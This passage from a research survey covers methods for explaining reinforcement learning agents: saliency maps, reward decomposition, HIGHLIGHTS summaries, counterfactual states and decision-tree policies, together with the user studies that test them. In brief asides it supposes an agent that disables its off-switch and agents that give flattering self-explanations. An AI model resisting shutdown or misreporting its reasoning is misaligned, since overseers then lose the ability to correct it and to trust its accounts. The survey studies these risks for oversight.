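Research on interpreting RL could have grown since 2017 and still fallen behind interpretability research in other areas of machine learning. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the web page on explaining RL both make this kind of comparison, and RL is plausibly a small part of interpretability research. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, which found 7,767 papers with both "machine learning" and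 "interpretability" in the title, abstract or keywords. The 250 or so papers in the survey by Saulières would be about 3 per cent of that number.

The comparison is rough because the Scopus figure counts all search results, including papers that mention interpretability only in passing, while Saulières chose papers for their methods. The same kind of search for RL would return many more than 250 results, so RL's true share could be several times larger. Even then, RL work would be a small minority of interpretability research.

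It is harder to tell whether RL's share of interpretability research has shrunk. The number of papers on the reading list rose from 5 in 2017 to 50 in 2022, so RL's share fell over that period only if the whole field grew more than tenfold. Between 2019 and 2022 the number rose by only a little over half, from 32 to 50, and the rest of the field could easily have grown faster. A year-by-year comparison of Scopus results for interpretability with and without the added term "reinforcement learning" could settle the matter, but none of the surveys discussed here includes one.

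### Less work by safety researchers?

Kirk and colleagues were writing for safety researchers and wanted to know what those researchers should work on. They complained that there was little research on RL agents, and that little of it aimed at methods for stronger AI systems or at the tasks that matter for alignment. A growing academic literature would not be enough for them if it did not address safety problems.

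Much of the literature has other aims. Bekkemoen argues for XRL by citing the needs of healthcare, driving, criminal justice and finance, and the right to an explanation of automated decisions in European data protection law. About half a dozen papers on the reading list have traffic signals or traffic lights in their titles. Others are about heating and ventilation, emergency control of power grids, docking ships and managing investment portfolios. An engineer who wants to know why a controller kept a light red may develop a method that also helps with the problems Krakovna raised, even though that was not the aim.

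Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on explaining RL agents come from safety researchers. The existing collections would be a poor basis for a count because they don't record authors' affiliations or motives. Safety researchers also publish some of their work on forums, which Bekkemoen's criteria exclude. The exchange about DeepMind's safety team suggests that a few people were doing such work in 2020.

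The requests of 2016 and 2017 were for work that mostly didn't exist yet, so safety researchers' output also couldn't have fallen much. If safety researchers then did less of this work than the people making the requests had hoped, an observer could easily remember that shortfall as a slowdown.

### Less work on internal mechanisms?

Most of the growth has been in explanations that don't identify the algorithm inside the network. Bekkemoen's twenty categories have 199 entries in total, slightly more than the number of studies, presumably because some studies belong in more than one category. Of these entries, 119 are for post-hoc methods. The largest category, with 34 entries, is agent distillation, or training a readable model to imitate the agent. Methods that identify the important parts of the input, including methods built into the agent, have 41 entries across more than one category.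 As in the corridor example, neither an imitation nor a list of important inputs shows how the agent chooses its actions.

Bekkemoen has no category for mechanistic interpretability. The closest is visual analytics, which has seven entries and covers interactive tools for exploring an agent's behaviour and internal representation. One of these tools, DRLViz, displays the contents of an agent's memory while the agent plays a first-person game, so that an expert can investigate the memory's role in the agent's decisions. Users have to work out for themselves what the tools' displays mean, and Bekkemoen thinks the tools suit people who already know RL well.

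Bekkemoen's suggestions for future research also show where work was missing in 2022. Many of the reviewed methods were based partly on ideas from supervised learning and explained an action only from its immediate context. Bekkemoen asked how to explain why a model-based agent predicts one future state rather than another, and how to explain an agent whose choices depend on an internal state as well as its current observation. Both questions are about what the agent computes between receiving an observation and acting on it.

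Judging by their titles, perhaps a dozen of the nearly 250 papers on the reading list are mainly about what a network represents or stores internally, including studies of a video-game agent's vision and of chess programs. Titles are a poor guide to content, so the real number may well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to make such papers common. The dozen date from 2016 to 2024, with more of them since 2019 than before. The complaint that few people study the internals of RL agents is therefore well supported, at least up to 2024, but there is no evidence that more people did so in 2017.

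## The view that an agent can be explained from its inputs, outputs and expected rewards

In most research on explaining RL agents, researchers change what the agent observes and examine its actions and expected rewards, without trying to work out how the network computes them. They defend this approach by pointing to the people who need explanations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of someone in a self-driving car who has to know when to take over. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a customer who tests an agent before accepting it. Both people need to predict behaviour and spot faults, and a diagram of the network's internal units would be of little use to them.

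The approach is also practical, because a method that needs only inputs and outputs works on almost any agent. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) used the same formula to explain moves by a Go-playing network and by Stockfish, a strong chess program that is not an RL agent.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, asked how much an agent's output changes when it loses information about one part of the screen. They first make a blurred copy A of the current frame I. Then they blend the copy into the original around one pixel, using a mask M that is close to 1 at that pixel and fades to 0 further away:

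I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

The network processes both frames, and the saliency of the pixel is

S = ½ ‖ u(I) − u(I′) ‖²

where u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. They repeat this at every fifth pixel and colour the frame by the results. A second map uses the value estimate in place of the action scores. They chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges of its own, which the network might treat as a new object.

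For example, suppose a pixel of the ball has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. If M is 0.5 at that pixel, its new brightness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose blurring the ball changes the scores for left, right and stay from (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.3). Then S = ½ (1 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.6. If blurring an empty corner only lowers the score for left to 1.9, S is 0.005, so the ball is bright on the map and the corner is dark.

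A weakness of the formula is that S can be large even when a blur doesn't change the action probabilities. If a blur raised all three scores by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But S would be 1.5, more than twice its value for the ball.

Greydanus's agent for Pong beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But their saliency maps suggested that while the agent lined up the shot, its policy depended on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable. A match against a different opponent would have tested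 this, but they offered the maps as the evidence.

Saliency maps also helped them debug agents that played badly. The maps showed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents ignored the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that there was no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

To test the maps against a known answer, they trained agents to copy a strong expert agent, whose most likely move was encoded in the brightness of "hint pixels" added to the top of each frame. Control agents received random hint pixels. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. This is good evidence that the method can find an input the agent relies on, although a cue that stays in one corner of the screen is an easy case for a heat map.

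They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hints, and asked which had the more robust strategy. After watching the plain videos, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the videos twice.

### Splitting the expected reward

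Saliency maps leave out what the agent expects to gain from an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, supply this by dividing the reward into types that people understand, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the types c

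In the corridor, the types could be "left reward" and "right reward". From cell 4, moving left is then worth 0.81 + 0 and moving right is worth 0 + 0.5. Decomposition is more useful when several types affect each action. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft by firing its engines. The table compares two actions, using invented numbers:

| Reward type | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
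|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −30 | +20 |
| Landing bonus | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Closeness to the pad | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Main-engine fuel | −30 | −8 | −22 |
| Side-engine fuel | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | +15 |

The agent fires the engine because 27 is more than 12, and the last column gives the reasons for and against. When there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation". This includes the smallest set of reasons in favour that outweighs all the reasons against, which add up to 24 here. The crash penalty alone contributes only 20, but adding the landing bonus brings the total to 35, so the set consists of those two. The explanation also includes enough of the reasons against to show why both are needed. Without the landing bonus, the advantage would be only 20, and the main-engine fuel penalty alone exceeds that.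 The short explanation is therefore that the agent fires to avoid a crash and land safely, despite the fuel it uses.

The agent has to learn these numbers in the right way. In an earlier algorithm, HRA, each component assumes that all later moves will be the best ones for its own reward type. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on a small grid with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. The HRA agent reached the cell below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until the episode ended. They found the cause in its separate Q-values. Taking the treasure would end the episode, but after any other move the agent expected to collect both the treasure and some gold, because the two expectations were based on different routes.

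Their own algorithm first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, and then moves every component towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

All the components therefore describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in the grid the network's estimates came very close to the exact values.

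In Lunar Lander, the explanations showed that the agent's choices were dominated by "shaping rewards", extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, for instance for approaching the pad. Even close to the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, the agent's preference depended mainly on the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The researchers also found that HRA sometimes predicted large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties, and traced this to the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights.

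Reward decomposition has a stronger claim to faithfulness than most of these methods, because the agent chooses the action with the highest total and the table contains the numbers behind that choice. But somebody has to split the reward before training, so the method is hard to apply to an agent that is already trained. The table also doesn't explain why the network predicts a crash, or what the crash would look like. Septon, Amitai and Amir make the second criticism in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, and combine reward decomposition with clips that contrast the outcomes of different actions.

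### Selecting the moments that matter

To learn about the policy as a whole, a user could watch the agent for hours, but most of what it does may be routine. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm makes a short film of important moments instead. It defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the importance is 0.19 in cell 2, about 0.17 in cell 3 and 0.31 in cell 4. A one-clip summary would therefore show the agent in cell 4, where a wrong move reduces its expected reward the most.

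For Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, each with the surrounding play. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the film and replacing that one only if the new state is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the films on three agents of different skill, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people recruited online watched films of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly selected clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips particularly misled people about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on.

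A second experiment with 48 people again found an advantage over random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Viewers' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, viewers chose more accurately between the middle and best agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident.

The importance measure relies on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the situations people would consider important. This is a serious problem for safety. If an agent expects the same reward whether or not it drives through a puddle that will destroy its electronics, the puddle has an importance of zero and won't appear in the film.

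### Changing the picture until the action changes

A user may also want to know what would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. For the corridor agent, which goes left when the lamp is on, a picture of the same corridor with the lamp off would show this. Olson and colleagues call such a picture a counterfactual state. If the agent takes action a in state s, a counterfactual state s′ differs as little as possible from s, but in it the agent takes a chosen alternative action, a′. In one of their examples from Space Invaders, removing a single enemy changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

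They produce these pictures with additional neural networks. One network compresses the activations in the last hidden layer of the agent's policy network into a shorter code, z₀. A search then looks for a nearby code z that makes the alternative action likely, by minimising

‖ z − z₀ ‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. Another network then redraws the frame from the new action probabilities and a description of the original frame. The researchers train the description to omit whatever would predict the agent's action, so the drawing network has to rely on the probabilities for details such as where the enemies are.

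Unlike the other methods here, this one reads and edits the agent's activations, although users see only pictures. The search makes a′ likely for the edited activations, but another network renders the picture from them, so someone would have to run the agent on the picture to confirm that it takes action a′. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a later method, GANterfactual-RL, that doesn't depend on the agent's architecture, and notes that researchers have seldom used counterfactual explanations in RL.

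Olson and colleagues tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use the generated pictures to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one. When they hid half the screen from the agent, it played only in the visible half, so the flaw was obvious. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers settled on hiding the agent's own ship from it and training it for longer, until its average score almost matched the normal agent's and people couldn't identify the flaw by watching. Participants identified the flawed agent more successfully with the generated pictures than with no explanation or with real frames from similar situations. Olson and colleagues left explaining the long-term consequences of a policy to future work.

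### Explanations in words

People can get a verbal account of an agent that doesn't use language. Hayes and Shah (2017) compared reviewing a robot's behaviour to debugging software, and developed a system that lets users ask what the robot does in different situations and why. A separate program composes the answers from records of the robot's behaviour, using concepts that people have defined in advance. For the corridor, it might answer "when do you go left?" with "when the lamp is on", if a programmer had defined "the lamp is on". Greydanus and colleagues objected that this is impractical for agents that learn from pixels, since nobody has defined concepts for them. But the agent doesn't write the answers, so it cannot learn to produce flattering ones, which was the danger in Krakovna's question about agents that explain themselves.

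### Testing what people conclude from saliency maps

Saliency maps became a common tool for explaining agents. Researchers later extended related methods to learned reward models and to the inner layers of a network that plays the video game CoinRun. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) asked whether the conclusions people drew from saliency maps were true.

They began with 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map. In 11 of these, they found 46 claims that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated a bright area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with additional evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were too vague to test. One of their examples was a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which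 matches what Zahavy and colleagues wrote about Seaquest.

Atrey and colleagues proposed that researchers state claims based on saliency maps in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. Researchers should then test the claim by changing the object in the game. Blurring pixels isn't an adequate test, because it produces images that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and change other parts of the game's state. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three hypotheses with three types of saliency map.

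The first claim was that a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels in the wall. The tunnel was bright on the original map. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted it sideways. Instead, the tunnel's brightness depended heavily on its position, and it faded when the bricks moved left. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

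The second hypothesis was that the agent playing Amidar used the score on the screen to guide its route, because the score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's performance by a different amount, but the score remained about as bright as before. Differences in brightness correlated only very weakly with differences in performance.

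Finally, they tested whether the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, as people viewing the maps might suppose. Over 1,000 frames, enemies were not consistently brighter on the maps when they were closer to the player. Moving the enemies towards or away from the player also had almost no effect on their brightness.

The experiments supported none of the three hypotheses. They cannot show how often explanations based on saliency maps fail in general, because the researchers chose hypotheses about popular or striking behaviour and tested them in only two games. The tunnel result might also mean that the agent recognises tunnels only in the places where it usually digs them. But the literature review shows that researchers had rarely tested their explanations, and the experiments show that such explanations need testing.

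In the Amidar score experiment, the saliency map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score harmed the agent's play, but the map didn't show how the agent used it. Zahavy and colleagues had suspected a similar dependence in Breakout but didn't test it. Intervening on the game answered that kind of question for Amidar without access to the network's activations. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

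### Can a better map meet the objection?

Puri and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, blamed some misleading saliency maps on the formulas behind them. They compared the formula of Greydanus and colleagues with one from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018). The latter measures how far the chosen action's Q-value falls when something is missing from the image. In chess, removing White's queen makes almost every move worse, so both formulas highlight the queen even when it has nothing to do with the move being explained.

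Their alternative, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into relative preferences that add up to 1. It then measures Δp, the drop in the preference for the chosen move when a piece is missing. It also measures D, how much the preferences among all the other moves change. The saliency of the piece is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

If removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp and S are both zero, which fixes the weakness in the blurring example. If Δp is 0.3 and the agent's relative preferences among the other moves stay the same, K is 1 and S is about 0.46. If Δp is still 0.3 but removing the piece changes those preferences a great deal, giving a D of 4, K falls to 0.2 and S to 0.24.

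Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without a saliency map for the correct move:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

By these figures, players did worse with the older maps than with no map, although the paper's text contradicts its table by describing the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none. SARFA's maps also more closely matched the pieces that three strong players marked as important in 100 puzzles. These are good results for a teaching aid, but they don't establish faithfulness, because a map can highlight the pieces an expert would mention even if the program chose the move for other reasons.

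Other replies test whether maps depend on what the network has learned. Olson and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image classifiers, some saliency methods gave the same results even after researchers had randomised the network's parameters, so those maps could not have been describing what the network had learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applies this kind of check to five methods on four games. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful In Deep Reinforcement Learning?* defends a narrower use of maps, to detect agents that earn high rewards by memorising a policy without learning to respond to their environment. The maps in the hint-pixel experiment also exposed dependence on the wrong input.

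### How much the explanations help people

Few studies have compared different kinds of explanation on the same task. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) did so with 124 non-experts and an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bar charts of the decomposed rewards, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers then scored how well each person understood the agent.

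People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Across the whole study, those who saw the reward bars did significantly better than those who didn't. Those who saw saliency maps did somewhat better, but this difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.086). The study supports reward decomposition more firmly than saliency maps, though it tested only one agent and one game.

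People who understand an agent can't always predict what it will do. Olson and colleagues cite a later study by Anderson's group in which people who used explanations to predict an agent's next action sometimes did worse than random guessing, because the agent succeeded in ways they found unintuitive. Olson and colleagues therefore asked participants to find a flawed agent instead.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also used a task with a definite right answer, identifying the agent's goal. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several agents divide tasks, such as those in a search-and-rescue mission. Each participant answered prediction questions with the new explanations and with an older kind, and they rated the new ones higher on every measure of quality. Ratings alone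 are weak evidence, because confidence tracked accuracy poorly in the HIGHLIGHTS study.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) studies a system that teaches people by recommending actions. It compares helpful explanations with no explanation and with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. Anderson and colleagues had no placebo group, so some of the benefit they measured could have come from people paying closer attention when they had something extra to look at.

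### Which questions can these methods answer?

The methods work best on questions about particular choices and situations. Saliency maps can suggest which visible features affect an action, and researchers can check this by changing those features in the game. Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain and lose by each action, if its designers trained it on separate reward types. HIGHLIGHTS helps people choose between agents, and counterfactual states can expose a fault that doesn't appear in ordinary play. These methods may be enough for a developer debugging an agent or a customer comparing two.

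None of the four explanations can distinguish the table agent from the look-ahead agent in the corridor. Hiding the lamp affects both agents' choices in the same way, and turning it off is the smallest change that makes either go right. Their expected returns are equal, so their decomposed rewards are the same and HIGHLIGHTS selects the same moment for each. An observer with all four explanations would still not know which agent will change course after finding a smaller reward at the left end.

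A researcher could tell the two apart from behaviour alone by lowering that reward, but would have to think of the right experiment and be able to run it safely. This is harder for Krakovna's off-switch. If researchers can't anticipate the situation that would give an agent a reason to disable the switch, they won't discover the danger by observing the agent's inputs and outputs in familiar situations.

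## The view that agents should be built so that people can read them

Some researchers think developers should build readable agents where they can, instead of training an opaque network and explaining it afterwards. If people can read an agent's policy, they don't have to infer it from behaviour. Suppose the corridor agent chooses its moves by the one-line rule about the lamp. Anyone who reads the rule knows that the agent will go left whenever the lamp is on, even after finding a smaller reward at the left end, because the rule doesn't depend on past rewards.

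### Rudin's argument and its form in RL

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the general case for building models that people can read, mostly with examples from criminal justice. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes the usual post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first completely, developers could use it and discard the original. But an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when.

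Even a model that closely imitates another model's predictions may rely on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's predictions. This model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She adds that a readable model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

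Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, and criticises DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme for illustrating the supposed trade-off with a graph that contains no data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data. But her claim mainly concerns data that already consist of meaningful quantities, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

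*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists interpretable RL as one of ten main challenges for the field. *SPOT* (2025) applies Rudin's argument to RL and proposes decision trees as policies. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the observation leads to an action. Good trees are hard to find because changing one test also changes which states the agent reaches later, so developers can't judge a tree on a fixed set of examples. According to *SPOT*, finding the best tree is generally NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. Many researchers therefore train a neural network first and use it to train the tree.

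### VIPER: a tree that learns from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed an algorithm of this kind called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network by RL. This is the teacher.
2. Play the game and record the states that come up. The teacher plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later round.
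3. Look up the action the teacher would take in each recorded state, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing states with larger weights more often.
5. Fit a new decision tree to the training set, and return to step 2.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The tree has to play in step 2 because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never reach, and it needs to learn how to recover from them. This idea comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. Bastani and colleagues added the weights:

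w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V and Q are the teacher's values, so the weight is the expected reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and following the teacher afterwards. For a teacher that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this equals the quantity HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important moments.

For example, suppose an agent balances a pole on a cart, and there are ten recorded states. In nine, the pole is nearly upright, and the teacher's Q-values are 100 for pushing left and 99 for pushing right, so each state has a weight of 1. In the tenth, the pole is about to fall, and the Q-values are 10 for left and 90 for right, so the weight is 80. The tenth state makes up a tenth of the original examples but, on average, 80/89, or 90%, of the new training set. A small tree might have to choose between getting only the tenth state wrong and getting four of the others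 wrong. The first option makes fewer mistakes, but its one mistake has a weight of 80, while the other four have a total weight of 4. Weighting therefore favours the second option, which keeps the pole up.

Bastani and colleagues also justify the weights mathematically. They prove that the return an imitator loses compared with the teacher equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states the imitator visits, where a is the imitator's action. The weight w(s) is the largest value this difference can take in state s, so an imitator that gets the heavily weighted states right can't lose much return.

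The trees scored as well as their teachers on three tasks and nearly as well on the fourth:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (a wall replaces the opponent) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

DAGGER needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. The nodes include both the tests and the actions at the ends of the branches.

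### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

VIPER's main purpose was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy has some property in every situation the proof covers. For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball. They expressed the ball's motion and the tree's tests as linear equations and inequalities, then used a program called Z3 to search for a case where the ball gets past the paddle.

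Z3 found that the paddle can move back and forth and miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen, even though the tree had played perfectly in testing. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that situation or by lengthening the paddle slightly. Z3 then proved that the repaired systems never lose if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

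The other proofs are more limited. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved, using simplified physics, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also found that the original network and its tree both had perfect scores but were not stable, meaning that the system would not settle at its target position. They had to train another tree from a different teacher to prove stability near the target.

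They couldn't prove that the Atari Pong tree wins, because they had no equations for the game. Instead, for five randomly chosen states, they calculated how much the observation could change before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds per state. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the states and had not finished after an hour in the fifth. Verifying the tree is faster, but a policy can pass this test and still choose a bad action.

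### Policies written as programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote policies as short programs. A developer first provides a "sketch", which sets the general form of the program and leaves gaps for an algorithm to fill. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed the program to switch between controllers of a type that engineers often use:

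output = c₁ × P + c₂ × I + c₃ × D

P is the difference between a target and the current sensor reading, I is the sum of the last five of these differences, and D depends on how much the reading has just changed. The algorithm had to find the numbers and the conditions for switching. It trained a neural network to drive, then searched for the program whose actions were closest to the network's. As in VIPER, the current program drove the car between rounds, and the network supplied the action it would have taken in each situation that came up.

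One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The other constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.42, the output in the middle of the track is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.08, so the car speeds up a little. Away from the middle, the output is about −0.08, so the car eases off. A reader can also see that the other 27 sensors do not affect the acceleration.

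The programs drove more slowly than the network, averaging 61.6 seconds a lap on the easier of two tracks, compared with 54.3 for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one, compared with 1 minute 50. But the programs completed laps on all four tracks that they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the program relies on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

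Verma and colleagues attribute some of this robustness to the sketch, which contained human knowledge about driving. Without a sketch, their algorithm couldn't find a program that completed the race within twelve hours. The results therefore show the benefit of expert knowledge as well as of a readable policy.

### Finding and removing a shortcut in Pong

In 2024, two papers with some of the same authors used readable policies to find and correct faults in agents that play Atari games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot converts the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree chooses an action from these relations. To produce the tree, a small neural network first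 learns to play from the relations, and VIPER then converts the network into a tree. People named every object and relation in advance.

The tree for Pong revealed an unexpected strategy. It compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated.

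To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play, both for the SCoBots and for ordinary neural network agents that had learned from the screen. Saliency maps for the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The opponent's paddle did matter to the networks, but the maps didn't show that they couldn't play without seeing it. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

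Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the same fault without retraining. Their algorithm, INTERPRETER, converts a trained network into a tree and writes the tree as a Python program of if-else statements. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle, so the researchers replaced that height with the height of the ball. The edited program played the normal game as well as before. It also still played well when the opponent stood still after returning the ball, a change that had lowered the original program's score.

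They also edited a program for Seaquest, the game in which Zahavy and colleagues had found a DQN neglecting the divers. The program shot enemies but rarely took the divers it had collected to the surface. They added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver to deliver, and the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

The Pong result clearly answers Krakovna's question about features specific to training, but only for one game. Delfosse and colleagues call the shortcut a misaligned goal. It may be more accurate to say that the agent learned to rely on the wrong cue, since nothing suggests it had a goal other than winning points.

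### Large trees

A person can follow a single decision in VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, which takes about nine tests if the tree is balanced. But few people could read all 769 nodes and understand the policy as a whole, and the tree for the half-cheetah is more than ten times larger. Kohler and colleagues argue that such trees are not interpretable in any useful sense. This matters less for Bastani and colleagues' purpose, which is verification, because a computer can verify a tree that is too large for people to read.

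Trees can be smaller if each test can be more complex. INTERPRETER can test the difference between two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. An ordinary tree needs many tests of single quantities to approximate this comparison. In the INTERPRETER experiments on Atari games, even large ordinary trees scored far below the networks.

Researchers disagree about how much VIPER's weights help. Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size scored about equally well on Atari Pong, possibly because they allowed tests of two quantities or limited tree size differently. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but argues that a better balance between size and performance is possible.

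Another approach is to cut branches from a finished tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) removed rarely used branches and tested the score after each cut. In one version of Lunar Lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves (branch ends) scored 237 on average, about 90% of the network's score. With 32 leaves, it still scored 206, or 78% of the network's score. But scores varied widely between episodes, and some trees of intermediate size did worse, including one with 126 leaves that scored 164.

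Ringer and Tokic measured readability by counting leaves and did not test whether people understood the smaller trees. Such tests are rare. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a workshop on readable agents and listed how to measure readability without user studies as an open question. For INTERPRETER, they asked only 19 machine learning practitioners to rate policies for one simple game, Pong, and its policies received higher ratings than those from three other methods.

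### Inputs that people can name

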